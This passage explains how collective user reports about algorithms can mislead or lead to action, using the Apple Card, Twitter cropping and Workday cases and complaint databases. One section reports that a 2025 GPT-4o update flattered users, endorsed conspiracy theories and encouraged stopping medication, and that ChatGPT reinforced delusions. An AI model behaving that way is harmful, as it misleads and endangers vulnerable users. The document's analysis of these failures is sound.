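Some topics also attract a much larger share of posts than of use. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts fell into the three main categories of complaint, and at least 406 of them (30.5 per cent) involved emotional engagement. An OpenAI study had put companionship and social or emotional matters at 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Dai, Garcia and colleagues see the difference as a sign of how much this kind of use matters to people. It could also mean that attached users post more readily than others when something changes. An analyst who treated these posts as reports of harm and compared groups of users would have to allow for differences in reporting much larger than b = 1.5.

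A topic can also grow without any increase in harm. About a fifth of the posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, excluding those that also mentioned companionship, told a personal story of how it had helped. The alarm in October 2024 would have given OpenAI or a regulator a reason to read the posts, but somebody would still have had to judge whether the people writing them were better or worse off. The researchers also chose the topic knowing it had become important. They now update the analysis daily with new posts, so any future alarms will be a fairer test of the method.

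## How can a collective finding be wrong, and how is it checked?

Collecting more reports reduces random error but not errors that all the reports share. Pooled evidence about algorithms is prone to several such errors.

### Errors that more reports don't remove

Volunteers often join an investigation because the system has harmed them. Suppose Joan's bank wrongly refuses 6 per cent of qualified applicants, and anyone it has wrongly refused is ten times as likely as other applicants to join an audit. The share of volunteers with a wrongful refusal will be:

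(6% × 10) ÷ (6% × 10 + 94%) ≈ 39%

With 100 volunteers, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. With 10,000, it is one point, but the estimate is still about 39 per cent, so the larger audit is more precise but no closer to the true figure.

People also copy one another. Someone reads a complaint and describes their own experience in the same terms, or passes the story on as if it were a new case. Statisticians treat such reports as a cluster and calculate how many independent reports would carry the same information:

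effective number of reports = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reports, m is the number in each cluster, and r is the correlation within clusters. An r of 0 means that reports from the same cluster are no more alike than reports from different clusters, and an r of 1 means that every report in a cluster repeats the others.

The formula comes from adding up variances. If one report has variance σ², the total of n independent reports has variance nσ². Each report also has m − 1 partners in its cluster, and each partner adds rσ², so the variance grows to nσ² × (1 + (m − 1)r). For a thousand reports in clusters of 20 with r = 0.3:

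1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 1,000 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 149

If half of these reports mention a particular problem, the margin of error is eight percentage points instead of three. Finding 50 new clusters would double the effective number of reports, while making the existing 50 clusters ten times larger would raise it only from 149 to 165. With the same r, a million reports from a single viral thread would count as about 3.3 independent ones. An investigator who can't estimate r can cautiously count each cluster as one report.

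The Apple Card tweets show how misleading a raw count can be. Li and colleagues found evidence in only about 88 of the 2,408 tweets, and the most active account was a bot that combined headlines from conservative news sites.

Some people may deliberately send in false reports. Suppose a website has 200 genuine reports about Joan's bank, 20 of them from women over 50, who make up 10 per cent of applicants. A rival lender could raise these women's share of the reports to 21 per cent by sending in 28 false ones. The bank could also use false reports to lower the share. If the women had really sent in 42 of the 200 reports, 80 false reports from men would reduce their share from 21 to 15 per cent.

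Searching many groups for a pattern also causes false alarms. Collecting more reports doesn't make them rarer, because a test at the usual 5 per cent standard has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at any sample size. The Bonferroni correction works when the analyst has a list of the comparisons, but not when somebody scrolls through complaints until a pattern stands out, because they have no such list.

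A finding can also become obsolete. Suppose the bank's software wrongly refuses 6 per cent of qualified applicants until the end of June, when an update cuts the rate to 1 per cent. If applications are spread evenly over the year, the average will be 3.5 per cent, which wasn't the rate in any month. More reports from the spring would only make the estimate of the old 6 per cent rate more precise.

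### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Advertisements described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman decided who could have one and how much they could borrow, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

On 7 November, David Heinemeier Hansson began tweeting that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's. In *About the Apple Card* (2019), Jamie Heinemeier Hansson wrote that she had held credit in the US for far longer than her husband, had no debts and had never paid late. Apple Card staff told her, "It's just the algorithm." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak tweeted that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its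 new Apple Card* (2019).

Within days, Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation on 9 November. Goldman replied that it didn't know applicants' gender or marital status. It said many people with surprisingly low limits had mainly used extra cards on a spouse's account, so they had little credit history of their own.

Like LinkedIn's denial, this was about the system's inputs and did not settle whether women and men got equal results. Forbidding a lender to use a characteristic can even widen the gap between groups, according to *Big Data and Discrimination*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review.

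In other couples, the wife got the higher limit. Wieczner and Morris (2019), in *The Apple Card’s Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women’s Credit Limits*, report that when Wieczner asked her husband to apply, he got a limit of $7,500. Hers was $20,000, although their credit scores were almost identical. One such couple disproves only the claim that wives always get less. But if husbands and wives had been equally likely to get the lower limit, the tweets might still have looked much the same, because couples like Wieczner's had little reason to join a thread about sexism.

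### What the regulator found

The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch until the first complaints. This period was sensible because it covered the system people had complained about and left out those who applied afterwards to test it.

The department's statisticians used regression to compare outcomes for women and men. In March 2021, the department reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of disparate treatment, which is the deliberate use of sex in lending decisions. It also did not find unlawful disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes.

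Goldman also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms. But the partners typically had different credit scores, and sometimes only one was named on the mortgage or had several credit cards.

The department did criticise how Goldman and Apple had treated customers. US law requires a lender to explain a refusal but not a low limit, so cardholders could not tell why their limits were low. Goldman had also made them wait six months to appeal, then dropped the rule after the publicity, which showed that it could have reviewed cases sooner. The department thought Goldman had rushed to meet internal deadlines and was unprepared for customers who were surprised by their limits.

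The complaints didn't represent everyone who has trouble borrowing. Nearly everyone who complained to the department did so because their earlier experience had led them to expect better terms. People used to being refused would have been less surprised, and perhaps less likely to complain.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later penalised both companies over the Apple Card. But *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* lists harms including slow refunds for disputed charges and unexpected interest, so the penalties don't confirm the claims about gender.

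### What the regulator's test could rule out

The sample was large enough to reveal even a small gap. If half of the 400,000 applicants were women and Goldman approved about half of each sex, chance would rarely produce a gap in approval rates of more than 0.3 percentage points. It is harder to assess what the department held constant when it compared women with men.

Suppose a lender gives $10,000 to everyone with a long credit history and $4,000 to everyone with a short one. If 70 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women have long histories, the average limits are:

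men: (70% × $10,000) + (30% × $4,000) = $8,200

women: (40% × $10,000) + (60% × $4,000) = $6,400

Women's credit limits are 22 per cent lower on average, but a woman and a man with equally long credit histories get the same limit. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) calls this "conditional statistical parity". A regression that held credit history constant would show no gap. The department's conclusion is therefore compatible with a large difference between women's and men's average limits.

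Such a difference can be lawful, because lenders may base terms on real differences in creditworthiness. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can still "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality", since past discrimination affects people's incomes and credit histories.

If the department held constant every piece of information that Goldman's software used, the test was even weaker. Software that never receives an applicant's sex gives the same credit limit to two people whose other details are identical, so an analyst who compares only such people will find no gap, however badly the software treats women as a group. The comparison can show that the lender secretly used applicants' sex or that staff made exceptions for men, but it can't show whether the lender was right to rely on the information it used.

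An analyst could find that out by checking whether women repay more reliably than men with the same score. If they do, women's scores are too low. The department reported no such test, and its data covered less than three months of a new card's life, too short a time for most unpaid debts to appear.

Outsiders can't tell which of these comparisons the department made, because it didn't publish the characteristics it held constant, the size of any remaining gap or the margin of error. It also didn't explain how it identified applicants' sex, which Goldman said it didn't know itself. If the department inferred sex from first names and got 5 per cent of each sex wrong, the measured gap would be about a tenth smaller than the real one, so a large gap would still show.

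The best-known complaint was probably not in the data, because the Heinemeier Hanssons lived in a state where spouses legally share property, and New York isn't one. The department also didn't publicly explain why a woman with a longer credit history and a higher score than her husband received a twentieth of his credit limit.

The technologist Liz O'Sullivan wrote in August 2021 that she had "no doubt" the algorithm discriminated and that the regulator's audit fell far short of modern standards, according to Li and colleagues. Her criticism of the audit is fair, at least about its openness, but it doesn't justify her certainty about the algorithm. The investigation is good evidence that Goldman didn't set lower limits for women because they were women. It is much weaker evidence about whether wives generally got lower limits than their husbands, which is what people had tweeted about.

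Fewer US regulators now look for disparate impact. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing such claims, in line with other federal agencies. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in October 2026 for removing or narrowing three long-standing protections in its fair-lending rules.

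### Twitter's study of its own cropping

Twitter's researchers had access to the cropping model itself, so they could run as many tests as they liked. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records people's gender and ethnic group, and sorted the photographs into Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

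To compare two groups, the researchers drew one photograph at random from each and joined the two side by side. The model scored every part of the combined picture for how likely it was to catch the eye, and the researchers recorded which photograph contained the highest-scoring point, where Twitter centred its crops. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of the six pairs of groups, compared with 200 times per pair in Twitter's earlier test.

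The model favoured white women over Black men 63.5 per cent of the time, when equal treatment would give 50 per cent. It favoured women over men strongly, and white people over Black people less strongly. The 63.5 per cent combines the effects of gender and race, so race alone made less difference.

Yee and colleagues' margin of error of one percentage point applies to their collection of photographs. It is too narrow for photographs in general, because they had only 213 pictures of white women and used each in about 47 of the 10,000 pairs. If results for the same picture had a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 pairs would be equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones and the margin would be 2.2 points, which is still far too small to explain the result.

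The study therefore confirmed the direction of the racial bias that users had suspected, but the bias was much weaker than the viral pictures suggested. The preview in those pictures had shown Mitch McConnell instead of Barack Obama wherever users placed the two men. When the study paired Black men with white women, the algorithm still chose the man more than a third of the time.

Yee and colleagues note that Twitter's software used only the highest-scoring point, so a tiny lead could decide the whole crop, which helps to explain the difference. If McConnell's face scored 0.51 and Obama's 0.50, a thousand people who posted the same picture would all see McConnell in the crop. In that case r would be 1, and their tests would count as one. Measuring how often white faces won would require different photographs.

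The researchers also scored each photograph on its own and compared the scores. The preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank, but the preference for women over men hardly changed. The racial preference therefore depended partly on the rest of the picture. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. One Twitter user had run 92 trials on a plain white background and found a preference for Black faces. That result fits other users' suggestion that the algorithm responded to contrast, but Yee and colleagues consider the explanation unproven.

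Another complaint was that the algorithm focused on women's bodies. The researchers examined 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, choosing tall pictures likely to show more than a head. At most three crops in each group missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. This is evidence that the fault is not common, although with 100 pictures in each group the true rate could be as high as 8 or 9 per cent.

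The study has important limits because Yee and colleagues worked for Twitter, inferred race from recorded ancestry, and used celebrity portraits joined in pairs. Such portraits aren't a sample of what people post, so nobody can calculate from the study how many real tweets had a Black person cropped out. But the team published its code and explained how to rebuild the collection of photographs, so outsiders can repeat the work, which isn't possible with the New York regulator's analysis.

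They also argued that equal rates wouldn't make automatic cropping harmless. Cropping one person out of a photograph means something different if the caption is about software engineers than if it is about criminals, and the model couldn't distinguish the two cases.

### A sequence of checks

The two cases suggest that an investigator should first try to reproduce a random sample of the reports, because the most striking ones are the least typical. If 28 of 228 reports about Joan's bank are false, a sample of 20 has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one false report. Outsiders could reproduce the Twitter tests by posting the same pictures. Repeating a credit decision would be harder, but they could ask both spouses for their offers and credit reports. A failed attempt to reproduce a report doesn't disprove it if the operator has since updated the system, so the investigator also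 needs the date of each report.

The next step is to settle on a hypothesis before collecting new data. In the Apple Card case, it could be true that wives get lower limits than their husbands but false that women get lower limits than men with the same credit history. Investigators should write down which claim they are testing, which groups they will compare, and how large a gap would matter. The earlier reports can suggest the hypothesis but can't confirm it, because the pattern in them is the reason for choosing it. Outsiders can write this plan themselves and publish it with a date.

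The investigator should then look for counterexamples, especially where two explanations predict different results. Goldman's explanation was that people with short credit histories got low limits, so the most informative couples are those in which the wife has the longer history, as Jamie Heinemeier Hansson said she did. On Twitter, the test on a white background showed that the preference for white faces didn't hold everywhere. Investigators can find such cases without the operator's help by asking for results of every kind instead of more examples of bias.

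A comparison group shows whether a pattern is specific to the people or system under suspicion. If women file 60 per cent of the complaints about Joan's bank, that means little if they also file 60 per cent of the complaints about other banks. Outsiders could have built a better comparison for the Apple Card. Applicants saw their offer before accepting it, and the application didn't affect their credit record unless they accepted. A consumer group could have recruited couples who hadn't yet applied, asked both partners to apply and then decline the offer, and collected their credit reports.

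Suppose the partner with the longer credit history got the higher limit in 80 per cent of couples where that partner was the husband, but in only 50 per cent where it was the wife. The length of their credit histories couldn't explain that difference. The group would need about 40 couples of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and would still have to check whether income or debts explained it.

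Comparing the finding with the operator's records comes last because outsiders usually can't do it alone. The records can show how many people were affected, what happened to those who never complained, and when the system was updated. Li and colleagues asked New York's regulator for the Apple Card applicants' data in January 2022. The regulator refused that June, partly because it accepted Goldman's argument that competitors could use the data to work out the bank's lending methods. When an operator releases its model, as Twitter did, outsiders can run their own tests, but they still don't know what happened to real users.

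Even investigators with legal powers may lack the data they need. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, studied 15 US legal actions and identified barriers to information and missing data on people's race or sex as two of the main problems. The records investigators do get may also be incomplete. If volunteers have kept 50 refusal letters from Joan's bank, a regulator can look for those 50 refusals in the bank's files. If ten are missing, the regulator shouldn't trust a refusal rate calculated from the files until the bank explains why.

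## What makes accumulated reports lead to action?

Within days of the first tweets about the Apple Card, Goldman Sachs raised the credit limits of the two women whose husbands had complained. That settled two complaints but didn't help anyone else with the same problem. Reports lead to changes in a system only if somebody combines them, draws a conclusion about the system and can act on it.

Dai, Raji and colleagues built these requirements into a design they call aggregated individual reporting, which they proposed in 2025 and revised in June 2026. It has three parts:

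1. People affected by one particular system report specific experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive, to find out how the system behaves.
3. Certain results lead the administrator to take action.

Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public scheme in mainstream use that did all this for an AI system. A website that collects complaints about any AI product would not qualify, because its reports concern many systems. Neither would a feedback form if staff answer each entry separately.

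The consumer organisation that collects reports about Joan's bank could commit in advance to publishing the result and asking the regulator to inspect a random sample of applications if the betting test flags a group at β = 1.5. If it made this commitment publicly, an awkward result would be harder to ignore.

How much evidence the administrator needs depends on the action. Suppose that withdrawing a software update would cost an operator £50,000, while leaving a real fault in place would cost its customers £1 million. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real is above:

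£50,000 ÷ £1,000,000 = 5%

A public accusation of discrimination needs far better evidence than that, because a false one does serious damage and is hard to take back.

### Who collects the reports

The administrator may be the operator, an organisation that uses the operator's product, or an outside body.

| Administrator | Example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | The reports, its own usage records and the dates of updates | The system itself |
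| Customer organisation | A hospital, for an AI note-taking product | The reports and how its own staff use the product | Its staff's use of the product |
| Outside body | A charity, for a bank's lending software | Little except the reports | Nothing directly, but it can go to the press or to court |

The operator is best placed to explain a wave of complaints, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, because it knows what it changed and when. It can also examine the conversations nobody complained about. Anthropic's Clio program groups conversations with its Claude models and describes each group. Clio shows what people use Claude for, not what they object to, but the same records could provide a denominator for reports of a particular fault.

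The operator also has the strongest reasons to limit a scheme's findings. Dai, Raji and colleagues warn that the operator may define the system too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them private.

Their example of a customer organisation is a hospital system whose clinicians wrote notes about mistakes made by an AI program that records medical appointments. Researchers grouped the notes and preliminarily found that some types of error could affect patient safety. If the program tended to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, for instance, the hospital could tell clinicians to check those entries and report the problem to the maker, but it would have to wait for the maker to fix the program.

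An outside body relies on pressure to get a company to act, and the results vary. Instacart stopped its price tests 13 days after the volunteers' findings came out. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's study of regretted videos but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.

Outside bodies also run out of money. Many depend on grants from foundations, and Dai, Raji and colleagues note that UberCheats, a browser extension that let couriers check whether Uber Eats had underpaid them, no longer exists. This is a particular problem for a scheme meant to detect changes over several years.

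### Resolving complaints or looking for patterns

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System and the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) both take reports from the public, but officials use them very differently.

Health officials monitor the vaccine reports for conditions that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine, as myocarditis did among young men. When they find one, they commission research or issue a warning rather than try to remedy each case. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that many side effects were first discovered through this reporting system.

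The CFPB passes complaints to the companies concerned, which have to respond. Littwin (2016) calls settling disputes the most fundamental reason for agencies to process complaints, because the sums are usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90 per cent of them to companies. Companies closed about 5.4 million, or 82 per cent of all complaints received, with an explanation or some form of relief. The figure includes letters defending the company's decision as well as refunds.

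A complaint system can help the people who complain without fixing the cause of their complaints. Suppose 200 people complain that Joan's bank wrongly refused them loans, and the bank reviews each case and grants all 200. If nobody noticed that 42 of the complaints came from women over 50, the software would go on refusing other women over 50 who never complain.

Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no further enforcement or legislation that has resulted from what people have learned from the CFPB's database. They blame the bureau's emphasis on individual complaints, since academic researchers have found worrying trends in the same data.

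The bureau describes its work differently. The CFPB's *Life cycle of an enforcement action* lists consumer complaints first among the sources that can prompt an investigation, ahead of whistleblowers' tips, referrals from other agencies, market intelligence and its own examinations. An older page, the CFPB's *The Bureau's enforcement work*, contains a similar list. As early as March 2013, when the bureau expanded its public database from about 19,000 complaints to more than 90,000, officials said they would use it to decide which investigations to prioritise, according to F&I and Showroom's *CFPB Opens Consumer Complaint Database to the Public* (2013).

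These pages show that complaints are supposed to influence enforcement, but none of them names a case that began with complaints, so they don't refute Dai, Raji and colleagues. Such a case would be hard for outsiders to recognise, because an investigation that starts with complaints may end in a lawsuit based on the company's own records. Complaints have probably affected what the bureau investigates, although there is no public example of a pattern in the database leading directly to a penalty.

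Finding patterns in complaints may be getting harder. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the bureau has said "fictitious claims" are overwhelming the system and has proposed cutting the team that handles complaints by 40 per cent from its size at the start of 2025. If many complaints are false, analysts would have to remove them before comparing companies or groups of customers.

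### Why news databases can't give failure rates

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, the OECD's monitor collects news headlines worldwide, and the MIT AI Risk Repository adds categories to entries from the AI Incident Database. Most entries are news events, and they can involve any AI system. Dai, Gradu and colleagues call these databases accident catalogues and distinguish them from databases of people's experiences with one system.

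An entry need not describe a failure of the technology. One concerns the New Orleans police's use of facial-recognition software that the city had banned. The entry would belong in the database even if the software had identified everyone correctly, because the complaint is about what the police did.

Entries also depend on what journalists cover. Suppose chatbot A appears in 12 entries and chatbot B in three, and A has four times as many users. They have the same number of entries per user, so they look equally safe. But if journalists are ten times as likely to write about a failure by A because it is famous, B's failure rate per user is actually ten times as high. Correcting for this requires knowing how many failures the press missed. One article may also cover a single conversation or thousands, as the entries about chatbots and self-harm did.

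These databases are still useful for finding out what kinds of harm have occurred, but an engineer needs more specific information to fix a particular system. Flaw disclosure is meant to provide that information. A person who finds a fault sends the details to someone who can correct it. Security researchers have long reported software vulnerabilities this way, and some companies pay rewards, known as bug bounties.

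Longpre and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing methods for disclosing AI flaws and the law that applies to them. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues, the Longpre paper also provides a worksheet for reports and an example of how to process those reports. A standard form helps because many complaints leave out details that staff need to reproduce a fault.

One specific flaw report can be more useful than many vague complaints. If Joan's bank learned that its software read "2019–2021: carer" as a criminal conviction, it could correct the error without counting how many people were affected. But a report about one refusal can't show whether women are refused more often than men. Dai, Raji and colleagues therefore suggest collecting reports with flaw-disclosure methods, then adding aggregation and a planned response. Without these additions, staff can close every report and still miss a pattern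 across them.

### Two complaints about ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of its excessive flattery, or sycophancy. Some users had given it ridiculous or provocative prompts to see how far it would go. Other posts showed it endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week after releasing it, and then published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

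At about the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in people who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Rolling Stone reported on such cases in May and The New York Times in June. OpenAI made no similar withdrawal and gave no immediate public account. In August, it acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

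Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that the difference had to do with where and how people complained. On Twitter, likes and reposts pushed many examples of the same fault to the top of people's feeds, which showed OpenAI that the fault was widespread and that users agreed it was bad. Reddit threads and magazine features told individual stories, which are less convincing evidence about a whole system. Examples of sycophancy were also easy to share because they were often funny or infuriating, and the problem seemed to affect everybody.

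They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, and they give another reason: delusions were harder to fix. The flattery had become much worse after one update in April, so OpenAI could restore the previous version. Many of the delusions had been developing for weeks and seemed to come from long series of conversations, so undoing that update could not have prevented them all.

Flattery was also easier for OpenAI to confirm than delusions. An employee could check for flattery in a minute by asking ChatGPT to judge a bad idea. To reproduce a delusion, the employee would need the user's entire history with ChatGPT, and even then it might be unclear whether ChatGPT had caused the illness or reinforced one that was already developing. The company may also have been more cautious about admitting responsibility for a psychiatric crisis than for an irritating personality.

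With only two cases that differ in all these ways, nobody can tell which difference mattered. Megan Cornish's LinkedIn test had the same problem, because the gender setting and the wording changed together.

The Claude Code complaints suggest that wide sharing isn't enough to get a fast response. They also spread widely, but Anthropic took weeks to explain them, perhaps because it had to separate several causes. Testing the conjecture properly would require comparing dozens of complaint waves by how widely people shared them, how many users were affected, and how easily the operator could reproduce and reverse the fault. The conjecture would have real support if widely shared complaints still got faster responses when the faults were equally easy to fix.

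### From one job applicant to 15,000

Courts offer a slower route that does not depend on the operator's goodwill. Dai, Gradu and colleagues note that many lawsuits over algorithmic discrimination begin with one person's experience and become claims on behalf of a large group. The best-known current example involves Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday and was rejected each time. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours, which made the plaintiffs suspect that no person had read the applications. Mobley complained in June 2021 to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces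 laws against workplace discrimination. The agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued Workday the following February, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

Mobley's record alone is weak evidence about the software. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is one offer for about every 13 applications, or 7.6 per cent. If each application had an independent 7.6 per cent chance, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be:

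(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

That is about one in 2,700. But the average covers all kinds of jobs and applicants. If Mobley was applying for more competitive jobs and his chance each time was 2 per cent, he would have a 13 per cent chance of 100 straight rejections. And with so many applicants, some would have long runs of rejections even if the software treated everyone fairly.

US law has two main ways to turn such a complaint into a group claim. In a collective action, which the federal age discrimination law uses, people have to opt in. A class action for damages normally covers everyone who fits the court's definition unless they opt out. The Workday plaintiffs are attempting both.

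In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to a collective of applicants aged 40 and over. Four other applicants had joined Mobley by then, each reporting hundreds of applications and almost no interviews. The judge did not decide whether Workday's software was biased. At this stage, a court asks little more than whether the claim is plausible and whether the members are "similarly situated", meaning they share a legal or factual issue that matters to their claims. The only direct result of approval is that other people receive notice of the case and can join it.

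Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and rejection rates, and that employers could turn the AI features on or off. The judge replied that the central question for all of them was whether Workday's recommendations put people over 40 at a disadvantage. Applicants can have had to compete on unfair terms whether or not they were qualified. Workday also suggested that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people, but the judge did not accept size as a reason to withhold notice.

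The next difficulty was finding out who was eligible to join the lawsuit. An applicant usually knows which employer rejected her but not whether that employer had switched on the AI features. The plaintiffs wanted people to choose the employers they had applied to from a full list of Workday's customers. According to HR Dive, Workday objected that this would harm its customers, and the judge let it instead give an independent administrator a list of employers that had enabled the features. The administrator would then check each person's eligibility. People had until 7 March 2026 to join, as the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks, announced in *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), and more than 15,000 did.

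The claims also grew in June 2026, when the judge allowed claims under California law on behalf of people who live and applied for jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly broke the law from its headquarters there. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Joan's theory about her bank is similar. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs did not follow the correct procedure for adding it.

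Workday denies all the claims. It says its technology considers only job qualifications and does not make hiring decisions.

### What 15,000 people can't prove

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to approve nationwide classes for claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. The court has not yet ruled on them.

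One difficulty is that the reports do not concern a single system. The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job advertisement, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features, using different data, and that each employer decides which to use and how. If the judge agrees that these differences are too great, she could find that the plaintiffs have no common question after all. The plaintiffs could try to answer this with separate evidence for each feature.

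Workday also says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. The eligibility check showed that people had applied to employers that used the features, but not necessarily that the software had processed a particular application or that a recruiter had looked at the result.

Another argument is that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to using the rejections as proof, since people were evidently failing to get jobs without Workday's AI too, but it is poor evidence that the AI had no effect. The plaintiffs joined the case because employers kept turning them down, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software made rejection much more likely.

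To measure the effect, an analyst would need applicants who did not join the case as well. Suppose that employers without the AI features interview 12 per cent of qualified applicants under 40 and 10 per cent of those over 40. Employers with the features interview 12 per cent and 6 per cent. The extra gap would be:

(12% − 6%) − (12% − 10%) = 4 percentage points

This is called a difference-in-differences comparison. It allows for the possibility that employers favoured younger people before any software was involved. It would still mislead if the employers that enabled the features were more biased to begin with, so it would be better to compare the same employers before and after they enabled the features.

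With about 1,750 independent applications in each of the four groups, the analyst would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such an effect. Workday's customers receive that many applications in minutes. The obstacle is that the data Workday handed over doesn't include age. Workday says this is why the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and that the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. An analyst might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates, but even if another 15,000 people joined the case, the ages of those who stayed out of it would still be missing.

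These gaps matter because plaintiffs who claim disparate impact must eventually show a significant disadvantage for a protected group, identify the specific practice they are challenging, and show that the practice caused the disadvantage. They can't do any of this with only a count of rejected applicants.

The hearing on both of Workday's requests is scheduled for 9 March 2027. If the judge broke up the collective, its members would have to continue individually. The strength of the evidence about the software would not change, but few people could afford to obtain and analyse it for a claim over one lost job.

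### Whether the law allows the claim

Good statistics help only if a court or agency is willing and able to use them. In April 2026, Workday and the plaintiffs were still arguing over the need for an immediate appeal to decide whether the age discrimination law permits the plaintiffs' disparate-impact claim, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

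The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, but they must pay for their own investigations and lack an agency's powers to demand records.

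State governments can sue without assembling a group of volunteers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't, and that it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Harms like those people described on Reddit in 2025 have therefore reached the courts. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

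To show that OpenAI misled the public, the states would have to establish what it told people, what it knew and whether ChatGPT matched the description. They would not have to show that ChatGPT harms one group more than another, as they would in a discrimination claim. If OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT was generally safe, one bad conversation wouldn't disprove that, and evidence of how often ChatGPT was unsafe would make the states' case much stronger.

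The EU gives complainants a more direct route to a regulator. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law. The complainant need not be the person harmed, so a consumer organisation could submit 200 people's reports about Joan's bank along with its own analysis.

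Authorities must take such complaints into account, but Article 85 doesn't specify how many should trigger an investigation or require an authority to look for patterns among them. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe the Act's provisions on public feedback as high-level, and the quality of the system will depend on how each authority applies them. The complaint must also allege a breach of the Act. Because the Act's duties take effect in stages, Joan would need to identify a duty that already applied to her bank's software.

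### What to send with the complaints

The CFPB's criteria for opening an investigation are a useful guide to what any authority will want. Its staff consider whether the alleged conduct would break a law the bureau enforces, whether a particular company seems responsible, and whether there is evidence of enough harm to justify the cost of investigating. They also consider whether another regulator is better placed to act and whether the case fits the bureau's resources and priorities.

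For Joan's bank, the consumer organisation should start with the law rather than the 200 complaints. To claim that the bank breaks its own published conditions, it should send copies of those conditions and the best-documented refusals. To claim sex discrimination, it should send the comparison between women and men, with the denominator and the assumptions about who reports. Some grievances won't support a legal claim, however many people share them. The women on LinkedIn, for example, would have to identify a law that entitles them to the same reach as men.

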